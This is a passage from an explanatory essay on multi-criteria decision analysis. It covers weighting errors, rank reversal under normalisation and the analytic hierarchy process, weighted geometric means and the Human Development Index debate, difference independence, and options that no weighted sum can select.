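Later experiments found that people adjust their weights to the range, but too little. Researchers often measure this with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if people leave their weights alone and 1 if they adjust them fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods and found too little adjustment with both. The average index was 0.34, according to a review by Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute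 Value Models*, compared three kinds of question, for which Monat reports an index of 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. People adjusted much more when the question mentioned the range, as swing and trade-off questions do, but still not fully.

Another weakness of swing weights is that the starting point affects the answers. The rating method that Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt taught starts from a low number for the least important criterion, while swing weighting starts from a high number for the best swing. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* compared the two methods on students choosing a mode of transport and found that the one with the low starting point gave lower weights to the least important criteria.

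Keeney wrote in 1992 that ignoring ranges was "the most common critical mistake". Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) note in *Best worst tradeoff method* that some methods still make it by deriving weights from perceived importance alone. The mistake doesn't always change the decision. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. A later section covers how often such errors matter in general.

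### Fixed scales

Errors are most likely when the options are nearly equal on a criterion people consider important. Monat gives an example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Scaling each criterion from 0 to 10 across the three cars gives the cheapest car 10 for price and the most expensive car 0. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points to 3.0 for the most expensive, although the most expensive car is better on the other three criteria and costs only $200 more.

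Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of the scale without looking at the options. The buyer names an excellent price, say $12,000, and a terrible one, $20,000. The $200 is then worth a quarter of a point, and the best car wins. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at an American university, using similar cars. They saw the three cars' figures first, but Monat told them to disregard these when rating the importance of each criterion. They also gave swing weights, using scales that ran from the worst to the best of the three cars. Under the swing weights, six people ranked the cheapest car above the middle one, which cost $100 more and was slightly better on fuel economy and style. Nobody did so under the fixed scales. Monat counts the six rankings as errors, but it isn't a mistake to prefer saving the $100.

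Fixing the ends of the scale is good practice, because a new option then can't change what a point means. Combining fixed ends with ratings of importance is riskier, because it works only if a buyer who gives price 70 per cent of the weight is thinking of the whole range from $12,000 to $20,000. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than the others, though Monat replies that they never asked people to name the ends of that range. Using swing weights with fixed scales does not correct for the range twice, although Monat doubts the practice because it seems to. The scale determines how much money a point represents, and the swing question determines how much that point is worth compared with a point on another criterion.

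### How normalisation can reverse a ranking

Many scoring procedures automatically normalise the raw figures, which means rescaling them so that criteria in different units become comparable. One common method divides each figure by the largest figure for that criterion. Suppose option A has raw figures of (100, 50) on two equally weighted criteria, and option B has (60, 80). A's scores become (1, 0.625) and B's become (0.6, 1), so A has the higher average, 0.81 to 0.80. Adding a third option, C, with (200, 10) raises the largest figure on the first criterion to 200. This halves the first score of both A and B, and B now has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.56.

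| Option | Raw figures | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 50) | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| B | (60, 80) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C | (200, 10) | – | 0.56 |

C doesn't win, but adding it puts B ahead of A. Before C was added, a unit of the second criterion was worth 100/80 = 1.25 units of the first, so B's lead of 30 on the second was worth 37.5, less than A's lead of 40 on the first. Now a unit of the second is worth 200/80 = 2.5 units of the first, and B's lead is worth 75. The weights are still equal, but the exchange rate has doubled. If the first criterion's weight relative to the second doubles along with its range, giving weights of 2/3 and 1/3, A is ahead again.

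Bouyssou and colleagues found the same thing with Thierry's cars. They divided each figure by the column maximum and applied weights that seemed to fit his preferences. Among all fourteen cars, the Nissan narrowly beat the Peugeot. When they repeated the calculation with only the four cars on his shortlist, the Peugeot was ahead, though the weights and the data for both cars were the same.

The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method devised by Thomas Saaty, has been the subject of a long dispute about such reversals. The person compares options two at a time on each criterion, using a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (an extreme preference, which the method treats as "nine times better"). The method turns these answers into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion. The person compares the criteria in the same way to get weights, and the method computes a weighted sum of each option's scores.

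If the person's ratios match the raw figures for A and B, A wins by 0.505 to 0.495. When C is added, the scores must still add up to 1, so those of A and B shrink, much more on the first criterion. B then beats A by 0.369 to 0.317. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described such reversals in 1983, and James Dyer criticised the method on similar grounds in 1990. The person judged the importance of the criteria without reference to the options, but the size of a point depends on which options are present. Dyer proposed asking about the move from the least preferred level of each criterion to the most preferred, which amounts to swing weighting. Bouyssou and colleagues note that this would contradict a basic principle of the method, that people can make judgements at each level of the hierarchy independently.

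Defenders reply that some reversals are legitimate, because people's preferences between two things can change when a third appears. A collector might prefer one print to another until a shop turns out to have a hundred copies of the first. Saaty and Luis Vargas published "The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal" in 1984, and *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* lists it among many contributions to the dispute. Saaty also distinguished comparing options with one another from rating each against a standard. With ratings, adding an option does not change the order of the others.

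The critics' argument is stronger. If rarity matters to the collector, the new copies change the print's score on rarity, and any method can record that. But in the example with A, B and C, no one's judgements have changed. Saaty's rule in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* seems to forbid such a reversal, because it requires ranks to stay the same unless the change in options also changes the criteria and the judgements. Rating options against fixed standards removes the problem, provided that the weights refer to the same standards.

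### Do averages have any meaning?

Wolfert (2026) claims in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* that the usual weighted averages, arithmetic and geometric, can produce rankings that carry no information about preference. The claim is based on Jonathan Barzilai's theory of preference function modelling. Barzilai argued in *Measurement and preference function modelling* (2005) that classical measurement theory does not justify adding or multiplying values. Wolfert sets out four axioms: (1) only differences between preference scores have meaning, since the scores have no natural zero; (2) scores on different criteria must be in commensurate units; (3) those scores must share a reference point; and (4) equivalent information must always lead to the same ranking.

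Wolfert's first example is a choice between two jobs. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, and job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6 and salary 0.4. With salaries in euros, A wins by 20,009 to 18,012. With salaries in thousands of euros, B wins by 30 to 29. Wolfert concludes that the weighted average fails.

But the example changes the unit without changing the weight. These weights make a point of growth worth €1.50 when salaries are in euros and €1,500 when they are in thousands of euros, so the two calculations represent different preferences. An analyst who multiplied the salary weight by 1,000 when changing the unit would get the same ranking both times.

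Wolfert's alternative is also a weighted sum. It first converts the scores on each criterion to z-scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The ranking then doesn't depend on whether salaries are in euros or thousands of euros, but it does depend on which options are present. With only two options, the better one on each criterion always gets +1 and the other −1, so B wins because 0.6 is more than 0.4. B would still win if its growth score were 15.1 and its salary €5,000. If a third job appears with a growth score of 60 and a salary of €48,000, the growth scores become far more spread out. B's five-point lead then counts for little, and A ranks ahead of B for as long as the third job is available.

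Wolfert is right to require commensurate units, and the criticism applies to anyone who weights raw figures without considering their scale. An additive value function meets this requirement if its weights come from swings or trade-offs. Wolfert also requires a common reference point, but this does not affect the ranking, because adding a constant to every option's score on a criterion changes all the totals equally.

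### Ordinal ratings

An exchange rate for a point makes sense only if all the points on a scale are the same size. A rating is ordinal if it gives only the order. For example, the magazines Thierry used graded several aspects of a car's braking as "serious deficiency", "below average", "average", "above average" or "exceptional". He coded these grades from 0 to 4 and averaged them, which assumes that the grades are equally spaced and that each aspect matters equally.

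Suppose one car gets "average" for all three aspects of its brakes, and another gets "exceptional", "below average" and "serious deficiency". With Thierry's codes, the first car averages 2 and the second 1.67. The codes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 represent the order of the grades equally well, but with them the first car still averages 2 and the second averages 2.33. The magazine gives no reason to prefer either set of codes. The averages are a reliable way to compare the cars only when every order-preserving coding ranks them the same way, for example when one car is at least as good as the other on every aspect.

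The problem disappears if the person can compare the steps between grades. Bouyssou and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference between "below average" and "average" is larger than the difference between "above average" and "exceptional". The answers turn the grades into something like the value scores from the bisection method, which can be added. Teams that score a bid or a job candidate from 1 to 5 rarely ask this, so they can't know whether two 3s are worth as much as a 5 and a 1.

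### Can unlike things be added at all?

Some critics reject the idea of an exchange rate between criteria. Elliot Temple, who writes about philosophy and decision-making, argues that adding weighted factors is mathematically unsound in general. We can add two lengths, converting feet to metres if necessary, but we can't add grams to minutes. Three apples plus two bananas, like 3x + 2y, can't be simplified to a single term without an equation that relates the two, and no equation relates a pet's cuteness to dollars. With seven factors, Temple says, we would need six such equations.

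People usually get round this by converting every factor into points of "goodness", but Temple argues that this only hides the difficulty. If cuteness and friendliness both convert to goodness, then cuteness converts to friendliness, and anyone who can't compare the two directly can't do it through goodness either. In practice people adjust the weights until the totals look reasonable, so they are relying on an opinion they already had. Temple suspects that college rankings work this way, with weights that favour Harvard's strengths.

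Temple accepts that some conversions work in narrow settings. Chess programs score a position by counting a rook as 5 pawns and a knight as 3.25, and they play very well. But Temple thinks few decisions in life are so self-contained, and proposes combining pass-or-fail judgements instead. A later section discusses this idea with the threshold rules.

The usual reply is that judgements of indifference supply the missing equations. A renter who is indifferent between saving 20 minutes of commuting time and saving £150 a month in rent has given a rate for converting one into the other, at least for that renter and in that range. With three criteria, two such judgements provide the two equations Temple asks for and fix all the ratios between the weights. Like the rate between dollars and yen, which Temple uses as an example of a valid conversion, these rates come from what people are willing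 to trade rather than from a law of nature.

Temple answers that this assumes the knowledge the method was supposed to provide. Methods for eliciting weights ask people to compare unlike things and write down the answers, without explaining how to arrive at them.

That is a fair description of the methods, but it is a different objection from the original one. If the renter can say what a shorter commute is worth, the criteria can be added, and the remaining complaint is that the sum doesn't teach the renter what to want, which it doesn't need to do. The renter may find two simple trade-offs easy and a choice among forty flats with three criteria very hard, and the sum lets the renter use the trade-offs to make the choice. It also exposes inconsistencies, such as a renter who would pay £10 a minute in one question and £20 in the next. Decision analysis needs a conversion rate that works for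 one person across one range, whereas Temple asks for one that works in every context.

Temple's worry is stronger as a claim about psychology. If most students keep the same weights when the range doubles, and if their answers shift with the number they start from, then some weights reflect the wording of the question more than any settled preference. The analyst should then ask in several ways and check whether the best option changes across the answers. A person who won't trade at all, such as the renter who refuses to live beside a motorway at any rent, has no trade-off rate to report. Temple's objection is correct for that person, and a weighted sum is the wrong model.

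## Multiplying scores instead of adding them

Flat A wins the weighted sum by 1.4 points despite scoring only 1 out of 10 for quiet. People who find that absurd often propose multiplying the scores instead of adding them, so that one very low score drags down the whole total. The usual formula is the weighted geometric mean, which turns each weight into an exponent:

G(a) = s₁(a)^w₁ × s₂(a)^w₂ × … × sₙ(a)^wₙ.

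As before, the weights add up to 1. For flat A the calculation is 9^0.4 × 9^0.4 × 1^0.2 = 5.80.

| Flat | Price (0.4) | Commute (0.4) | Quiet (0.2) | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.80 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.26 |

Flat B now wins narrowly. Its overall score is still 6 because it scores 6 on every criterion, while any option with uneven scores gets less than it would from the weighted sum.

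The weights are still exchange rates, but between percentage changes in the scores rather than between points. Raising the price score by 1 per cent raises the total by about 0.4 per cent, and raising quiet by 1 per cent raises it by about 0.2 per cent. The exchange rate in points therefore depends on the flat's scores. At flat B's scores, a small improvement in quiet is worth half as much as an equal improvement in price, just as in the weighted sum, but at flat A's scores it is worth 4.5 times as much as an equal improvement in price.

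### Products as sums of logarithms

Logarithms turn products into sums. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

ln G(a) = w₁ ln s₁(a) + w₂ ln s₂(a) + … + wₙ ln sₙ(a).

The logarithm is an increasing function, so both versions rank the options in the same order. For the three flats, the sums are 1.76, 1.79 and 1.66. The second version is an additive value function in which every curve is a logarithm, so ranking options by their weighted geometric mean is equivalent to ranking them by a sum, as long as every score is positive.

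The geometric mean drops only one of the weighted sum's five premises, that value is proportional to score. It still assumes that the criteria are independent and lets high scores compensate for low ones. For example, a flat with 10 for price, 10 for commute and 1 for quiet would score 6.31 and beat flat B.

A renter can make bad scores hurt more than good scores help without multiplying. The flattening curve used earlier also put B first, and an analyst can draw a different curve for each criterion. The geometric mean applies the same curve to every criterion, even though that curve may suit noise but not rent. The curve is steep at low scores, where going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 5 to 10.

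Multiplying scores removes one of the problems with units. In Wolfert's choice between two jobs, the winner depended on whether the salaries were in euros or thousands of euros. With a geometric mean, the job with more growth wins either way, because a change of unit multiplies both totals by the same number. Dividing each column by its largest figure doesn't change the ranking either, for the same reason. In the earlier example where adding option C put B ahead of A, the geometric mean keeps A slightly ahead of B with or without C.

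### What happens at zero

Adding a constant to every score, however, can change which flat has the higher geometric mean. Scoring the flats from 10 to 20 leaves the gaps between the weighted sums unchanged, but it makes the geometric means 17.0 for A and 16.0 for B, so A wins. Because the geometric mean depends on where zero is, it makes sense only if a score of zero means having none of what is being scored.

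Many scales have no such zero. Spreadsheets often rescale each criterion so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Flat B is worst on price, C on commute and A on quiet, so after this rescaling all three flats have a geometric mean of 0. Z-scores, which measure distance from the average, are even less suitable because about half are negative.

Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms only when every score is above zero, because zero has no logarithm. Two flats that score 0 for quiet each total 0, even if one costs half as much as the other. Rent then affects the comparison only if the flats score above 0 for quiet, which violates preferential independence. A better score for rent or commute also can't compensate for a 0, because the total stays at 0. A renter who multiplies scores only to make low ones count for more may not want either consequence.

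Sometimes both are right. A charity researcher made up an example in which a foundation that delivers cheap medicine for a painful disease is deciding where to expand:

| Country | Presence of the disease (0.30) | Lack of diagnostic tools (0.25) | Ease of starting a charity (0.20) | Few similar charities (0.25) | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abiertia | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6.10 | 5.59 |
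| Astheniland | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| Vitaris Islands | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6.80 | 4.74 |
| Saludistan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum sends the foundation to Saludistan, where nobody has the disease. The geometric mean gives Saludistan 0 and puts Astheniland first.

The sum fails here because the criteria are stages in producing one result. The number of people the foundation cures is roughly the number of patients, times the share whom nobody else would treat, times the chance that the programme gets going. If the foundation can estimate these quantities, it should multiply them without weights. Doubling the number of patients should double the benefit, but with a weight of 0.3 as an exponent, it raises the score by only 23 per cent. If the programme has several separate effects, such as curing patients and training nurses, the foundation can calculate each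 as a product and then add them.

Quick scores from 0 to 10 are poor substitutes for such estimates. In the same researcher's comparison of animal causes in the Netherlands, working animals score 1 for the scale of the problem because the country has hardly any, apart from some police and army dogs. Farmed animals score 10. The weighted sum ranks working animals second, ahead of pets, which the researcher gives as a reason to use the geometric mean. But the geometric mean also ranks them second, with 5.50 to 4.81 for pets. Scores of 1 and 10 imply that the problem is a tenth as large for working animals as for farmed animals, but the real ratio is far smaller. If working animals scored 0.1 for scale, their geometric mean would fall to 3.47 and they would rank last.

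Other researchers who build these models warn that a product is more sensitive to a mistake in a single factor. Saludistan, for example, has the worst diagnostic tools of the four countries, so its doctors may be missing the disease. If its true score for presence were 3 instead of 0, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 6.97 and it would be the best choice, while its weighted sum would rise only from 7.0 to 7.9. When the data are poor, the researchers suggest either keeping the sum or trying a range of values for each uncertain factor. One of them adds that a factor may dominate the result because it really does matter that much.

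A zero on one criterion is also no reason to reject an option whose merits don't depend on each other. For example, a reader who wants an exciting and funny book may still be happy with a thriller that has no jokes.

Some analysts replace each zero in a geometric mean with a small positive number. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, objects that the result then depends on which number they pick. For one United Nations index, the analysts recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1 per cent, and Anand asks why they did not choose 0.01 per cent. In an equally weighted geometric mean of three figures, using 0.1 instead of 0.01 more than doubles the result. Anand argues that if the data are valid and the formula can't handle them, the analyst should change the formula.

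### When the size of an improvement depends on the other scores

Even when all the scores are positive and an additive value function exists, an analyst can easily build the wrong one. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain how in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, which presents an argument between the two of them. Smith first thinks that preferential independence is enough to justify adding the scores. Dyer replies that whether it is enough depends on how the analyst obtained the value curve for each criterion.

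In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years, and then by a third factor for how much they can consume each year. Quality is 0 for a state comparable with death and 1 for perfect health. The person's trade-offs between any two criteria don't depend on the third, so their preferences are independent. The additive function that represents them is the logarithm of the product:

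ln(quality) + 0.5 × ln(years) + ln(value of consumption).

The analyst doesn't know any of this and uses bisection, asking which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1. For any given length of life, this person's value is proportional to quality, so the natural answer is 0.6. But the additive function requires 0.447, whose logarithm is halfway between those of 0.2 and 1.

To get 0.447, the analyst would have to measure each improvement in quality by the years of life a person would give up for it. Someone facing 50 years at quality 0.2 would give up 40 of them to raise their quality to 0.447, and someone facing 50 years at 0.447 would also give up 40 for perfect health. The two improvements are therefore worth the same number of years. If the midpoint were 0.6, the person would give up about 44 years for the first improvement and only 32 for the second. Smith and Dyer consider these questions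 so hard that almost nobody asks them, and they know of only one application of the method.

An analyst who accepts 0.6 will draw a straight line for quality and a square-root curve for years, and then add the two. Suppose the scales run from 0.2 to 1 for quality and from 0 to 50 for years, consumption is fixed, and the two criteria have equal weights:

| Option | Wrongly built sum | Quality × √years |
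|---|---|---|
| 0 years in perfect health | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 12.5 years at quality 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 1.41 |

Adding the scores ranks dying at once in perfect health above living for more than 12 years. Swing weighting doesn't fix this because it starts from zero years at quality 0.2, where better health is worth nothing. Years therefore get all the weight, and quality doesn't affect the sum.

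This person violates a condition called difference independence. A criterion is difference independent of the others if improving it from one level to another is worth the same amount whatever the levels of the other criteria. For this person, going from quality 0.2 to perfect health is worth 5.66 over 50 years but only 0.8 over one year. Difference independence concerns how much better one option is than another, whereas preferential independence concerns only which option the person prefers.

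Dyer and Rakesh Sarin showed in 1979 that the analyst can ask about each criterion separately and add the results if the criteria are preferentially independent, one criterion is difference independent of the rest, and a larger improvement always leads to a better option. If no criterion is difference independent, a weaker condition may still hold, in which the *order* of improvements on a criterion stays the same whatever the levels of the other criteria, though their sizes change. Together with preferential independence, this condition means that either a sum or a product will represent both the person's preferences and the sizes of the improvements, and the person in the example needs the product.

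Smith and Dyer cite a 1998 study that assumes difference independence without mentioning it. Its model scored 43 ideas for future US Air Force systems on 134 criteria. Before drawing each curve, the team agreed on its general shape, such as a straight line or an S. But a curve's shape means little without difference independence. For the person who multiplies, a product with a straight line for quality represents the same preferences as a sum with a logarithmic curve for quality.

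Some economists doubt that questions about the size of an improvement mean anything. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if asked such a question, he would ask what it meant. Smith shares some of the doubt and suggests using money instead. A doctor choosing between posts might be indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, which makes Los Angeles worth $20,000 more than Ann Arbor. The analyst could value every location and every level of prestige this way and add the amounts to the salary. Dyer points out that this works only if the $20,000 difference is the same at any salary, which is difference independence again. The method also makes value linear in money. Smith concedes that the two approaches lead to the same result.

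Analysts can test the condition with one extra question per criterion. For quiet, they can ask a renter whether raising the score from 3 to 6 feels like as large an improvement in a cheap, well-placed flat as in an expensive, remote one. If it does, the renter can add scores obtained by bisection. If the improvement grows in proportion to how good the rest of the flat is, the renter should multiply the scores, provided they have a true zero.

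### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used to rank countries since 1990, is a well-known example of a switch from adding scores to multiplying them. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP rescales each to a score between 0 and 1 using a fixed minimum and maximum, and it uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less for people who are already rich. Until 2010 the index was the average of the three scores, and since then it has been their geometric mean, with equal weights. The latest figures are in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

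For most countries, the geometric mean and the plain average are close. In the worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, and the plain average is 0.525.

UNDP wanted to stop countries from offsetting failure in one area with success in another at a fixed rate. Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the Human Development Index, argued in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before. Under a plain average, an extra year of life expectancy adds the same number of points before and after the epidemic.

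An index that combines income and life expectancy has an exchange rate between them, the extra income that makes up for losing a year of life. Ravallion calculated this rate for the new formula in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). It is $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. So if a policy raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year, the country's index would go up.

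The 51 cents is so low because Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero. Its income was $176 a person and the minimum was $163, so the score was only about 0.01. A geometric mean depends on percentage changes in each score, so a tiny increase in a score near zero raises the mean a lot. Under a plain average with the same minimum and maximum values, a year of life would have been worth about 10 per cent of average income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

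The location of zero matters as much as it did for the flats. If UNDP had set the minimum income at $100 in 2010, as it does now, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth nearly $4 instead of 51 cents. UNDP calls its minimums "natural zeros". It puts the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a lower one. The case for $100 is weaker. UNDP argues only that the minimum should be low, because official figures miss a lot of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves.

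Rodríguez replied that Ravallion had misread the index, which measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do with their lives, and is not a utility function. He argued that the dollar value of a year of life should differ enormously between rich and poor, because income matters a great deal to the capabilities of the poor and very little to those of the rich. He added that the new formula had barely affected Africa's standing. Its average index was 62.3 per cent of the world's, and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old formula.

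The argument about income is right, but it explains only part of the gap. The old formula also used the logarithm of income, which on its own makes a year of life worth 460 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, because that is the ratio of their incomes. Under the new formula, a year of life is worth over 17,000 times more. The rest of the gap comes from multiplying the scores and from Zimbabwe being so close to the minimum.

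In his reply, Rodríguez had also denied that the index's exchange rate puts a value on longevity. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because the complaint that the old index made its components perfect substitutes was itself a complaint about its exchange rates. Ravallion agreed with dropping perfect substitution, but said that UNDP could have done so with an index that Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003, which applies a flattening curve to each figure and then adds the results. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version also treats income like the other two components, without giving a reason.

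Both sides were therefore proposing additive value functions. A geometric mean ranks countries by a sum of logarithms, and Chakravarty's index ranks them by a sum of gentler curves. Their dispute about rankings is over how steep the curves should be near the bottom of each scale and where that bottom should be set.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that in the new index, an extra year of education is worth many times what it adds to people's earnings. Within education, UNDP chose to take a plain average of the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that children can expect, rather than multiply them, so that countries where few adults went to school get full credit for enrolling their children.

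Anand, who had worked with Amartya Sen on UNDP's earlier indices, wants UNDP to return to the plain average for the whole index. UNDP had said that the geometric mean would keep changes in any component from going unnoticed. Anand points out that a country with component scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 could raise the first to 0.8 and still have an index of 0, whereas its plain average would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. Ravallion had calculated that Zimbabwe, which ranked last, would need a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next country through longer lives alone.

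Anand's main objection is ethical. Under the new formula, an extra year of life adds fewer points in a poor country than in a rich one with the same life expectancy. This matters only if the size of a point gain is meaningful, because the extra year raises the index by the same percentage in both countries, and countries rank the same whether gains are measured in points or percentages. UNDP does treat points as meaningful, for example when it reports that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. This use assumes that differences in the index measure the size of an improvement, so the objection applies. Ravallion's exchange rates don't depend on that assumption, because they are the same whether one uses the product or the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

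Eduardo Zambrano (2011) defended the new index on UNDP's own terms in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, showing that, unlike the old formula, it penalises uneven development as well as low development. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) concluded that Chakravarty's approach gives more sensible exchange rates, while UNDP's gives more sensible rankings. However, the competing formulas rank countries in much the same order, according to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*.

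## Options that no set of weights can select

A renter who likes flat B can find weights that put it first. With 0.1 on price, 0.5 on commute and 0.4 on quiet, B scores 6.0, A scores 5.8 and C scores 5.1. Some options have no such weights, although nothing dominates them. Lust, in *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts*, gives an example with three criteria, on which higher scores are better:

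| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| S | 14 | 12 | 11 |

S is the most balanced of the four, and someone who dislikes lopsided options might well choose it. It never wins a weighted sum.

To see why, let the weights be a, b and c, with none of them negative and a total of 1. Every score is at least 10, so each option's total is 10 plus the weighted sum of the amounts by which its scores exceed 10. The totals are 10 + 8a for P, 10 + 8b for Q, 10 + 8c for R and 10 + 4a + 2b + c for S. If m is the largest weight, the best of P, Q and R has a total of 10 + 8m, while S has at most 10 + 7m, so S is behind by at least m. Because the three weights add up to 1, m is at least a third, and S is therefore always at least a third of a point behind. The gap is smallest when the weights are equal, with S at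 12.33 and the other three at 12.67.

S can still rank second. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, P scores 14, S scores 12.8, Q scores 12.4 and R scores 11.6. If P is removed, S wins. Whether any weights can select an option therefore depends on which other options are available.

### Blends that nobody can choose

A blend of one half P, one quarter Q and one quarter R also explains the result. The blend scores (14, 12, 12), so it dominates S. Under any weights, its total is half of P's total plus a quarter each of Q's and R's, so at least one of those three options scores as high as the blend. The blend never scores lower than S, and it scores higher whenever criterion 3 has positive weight.

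But if the options are flats, nobody can rent half of one and a quarter of two others, so a weighted sum passes over S because of an option that doesn't exist. Bouyssou (1999), in *Using DEA as a tool for MCDM*, calls options like S "convex dominated" and gives a test for them. A computer searches for weights that make the option best. If there are none, the same calculation finds the blend that beats it and how far the option falls short. S falls short by 2.7 per cent, because raising all three of its scores by that much would bring it level with the others at equal weights.

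Bouyssou criticises a proposal to rank options by how well each does under the weights that favour it most. That method places every option that can win a weighted sum above every option that cannot. Bouyssou objects that some convex-dominated options are attractive enough to rank above most of the others, as S arguably is.

Sometimes the blend is a real option. Suppose P, Q and R are three ways of spending a budget, the money can be split among them in any proportion, and the results split in the same way. Then half of P with a quarter each of Q and R is a workable plan, and it is better than S. Isermann proved in 1974 that if all the criteria and constraints are linear and the quantities can vary continuously, every undominated solution has the best weighted sum for some set of weights (recounted in Könen and Stiglmayr, 2025, *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*).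 Weights can miss an undominated option when the options can't be divided, like flats or job candidates, or when the results don't change in proportion to the inputs.

### Tilting a line against the options

The geometry is easiest to see with two criteria. Lust's smaller example has three options, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.7), which can be plotted with one criterion on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. If the line starts beyond the points, where both scores are high, and slides inwards without turning, the first option it touches has the largest weighted sum. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it remains straight.

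The convex hull of the three options and every point worse than one of them is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them all. The band runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and (0.2, 0.7) lies just inside it because its scores add up to 0.9 instead of 1. A straight line moving in from outside reaches the band first, so whatever its slope, it touches one of the other two options before (0.2, 0.7). With three criteria, the line becomes a plane. P, Q and R lie on the plane where the scores add up to 38, and S lies behind it because its scores add up to 37.

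An undominated option that wins for some set of weights is called supported, and one that wins for none is unsupported. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves the basic facts about both kinds by dividing the possible weights according to which option wins. In Lust's example, P wins when a is the largest weight, Q when b is, and R when c is. These three cases cover all possible weights, so S never wins.

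Könen and Stiglmayr point out that researchers disagree about whether a weight of zero is allowed. Take options with scores of (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0). With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, all three tie at 1. If the third criterion gets any positive weight, (1, 1, 0) scores lower than at least one of the others. Könen and Stiglmayr call an option like this weakly supported.

### Trade-off curves with gaps

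Someone unsure of the weights may try many of them and see which options score highest. Engineers do this to map a trade-off curve, the set of all undominated designs, for example by running an optimisation program with a hundred different weightings of cost and strength and plotting the results. Where the curve bends inwards, away from the ideal, the designs are unsupported and the sweep misses them. Trying more weightings doesn't help, because the highest-scoring design jumps from one side of the bend to the other as the weights change.

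The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* warns that evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced designs, even where weights can reach every point on the curve. The slope changes quickly at a sharp bend, so many of the weights lead to nearly the same design.

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, found both problems in structural design. In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put material and where to leave holes. In one test, the program designed an L-shaped bracket to be stiff with a low peak stress. The stiffest designs use the sharp inner corner of the L, where stress concentrates, while those with the lowest stress avoid it. The curve dents inwards where the designs detach from the corner, and a sweep of 20 weights left a large gap there. In another test, on a beam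 under two different loads, 30 weights gave a cluster of designs at the bend in the curve and a gap where the best layout changed.

Some of these dents arise because the parts have a minimum thickness. De Weer and colleagues show this with frames of two, four and eight bars, which are simple enough to solve exactly. As the designer uses less material, the bars of the eight-bar frame get thinner until all of them reach the minimum. That frame can't get any lighter, so the best design jumps to four bars, and later to two. Each frame behaves like an indivisible option even though the thickness of its bars varies continuously, and the jumps make the curve discontinuous. With no minimum thickness, the eight-bar frame would remain the best and the curve would be smooth and convex.

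Linear weighting doesn't cause every gap in these tests. The program finds designs that are better than similar ones but may not be the best overall, and a tiny change in the weights can lead to a quite different layout. In one problem, which compared stiffness under a steady load with stiffness under a vibrating one, the weighted sum covered slightly more of the trade-off region than the other methods did.

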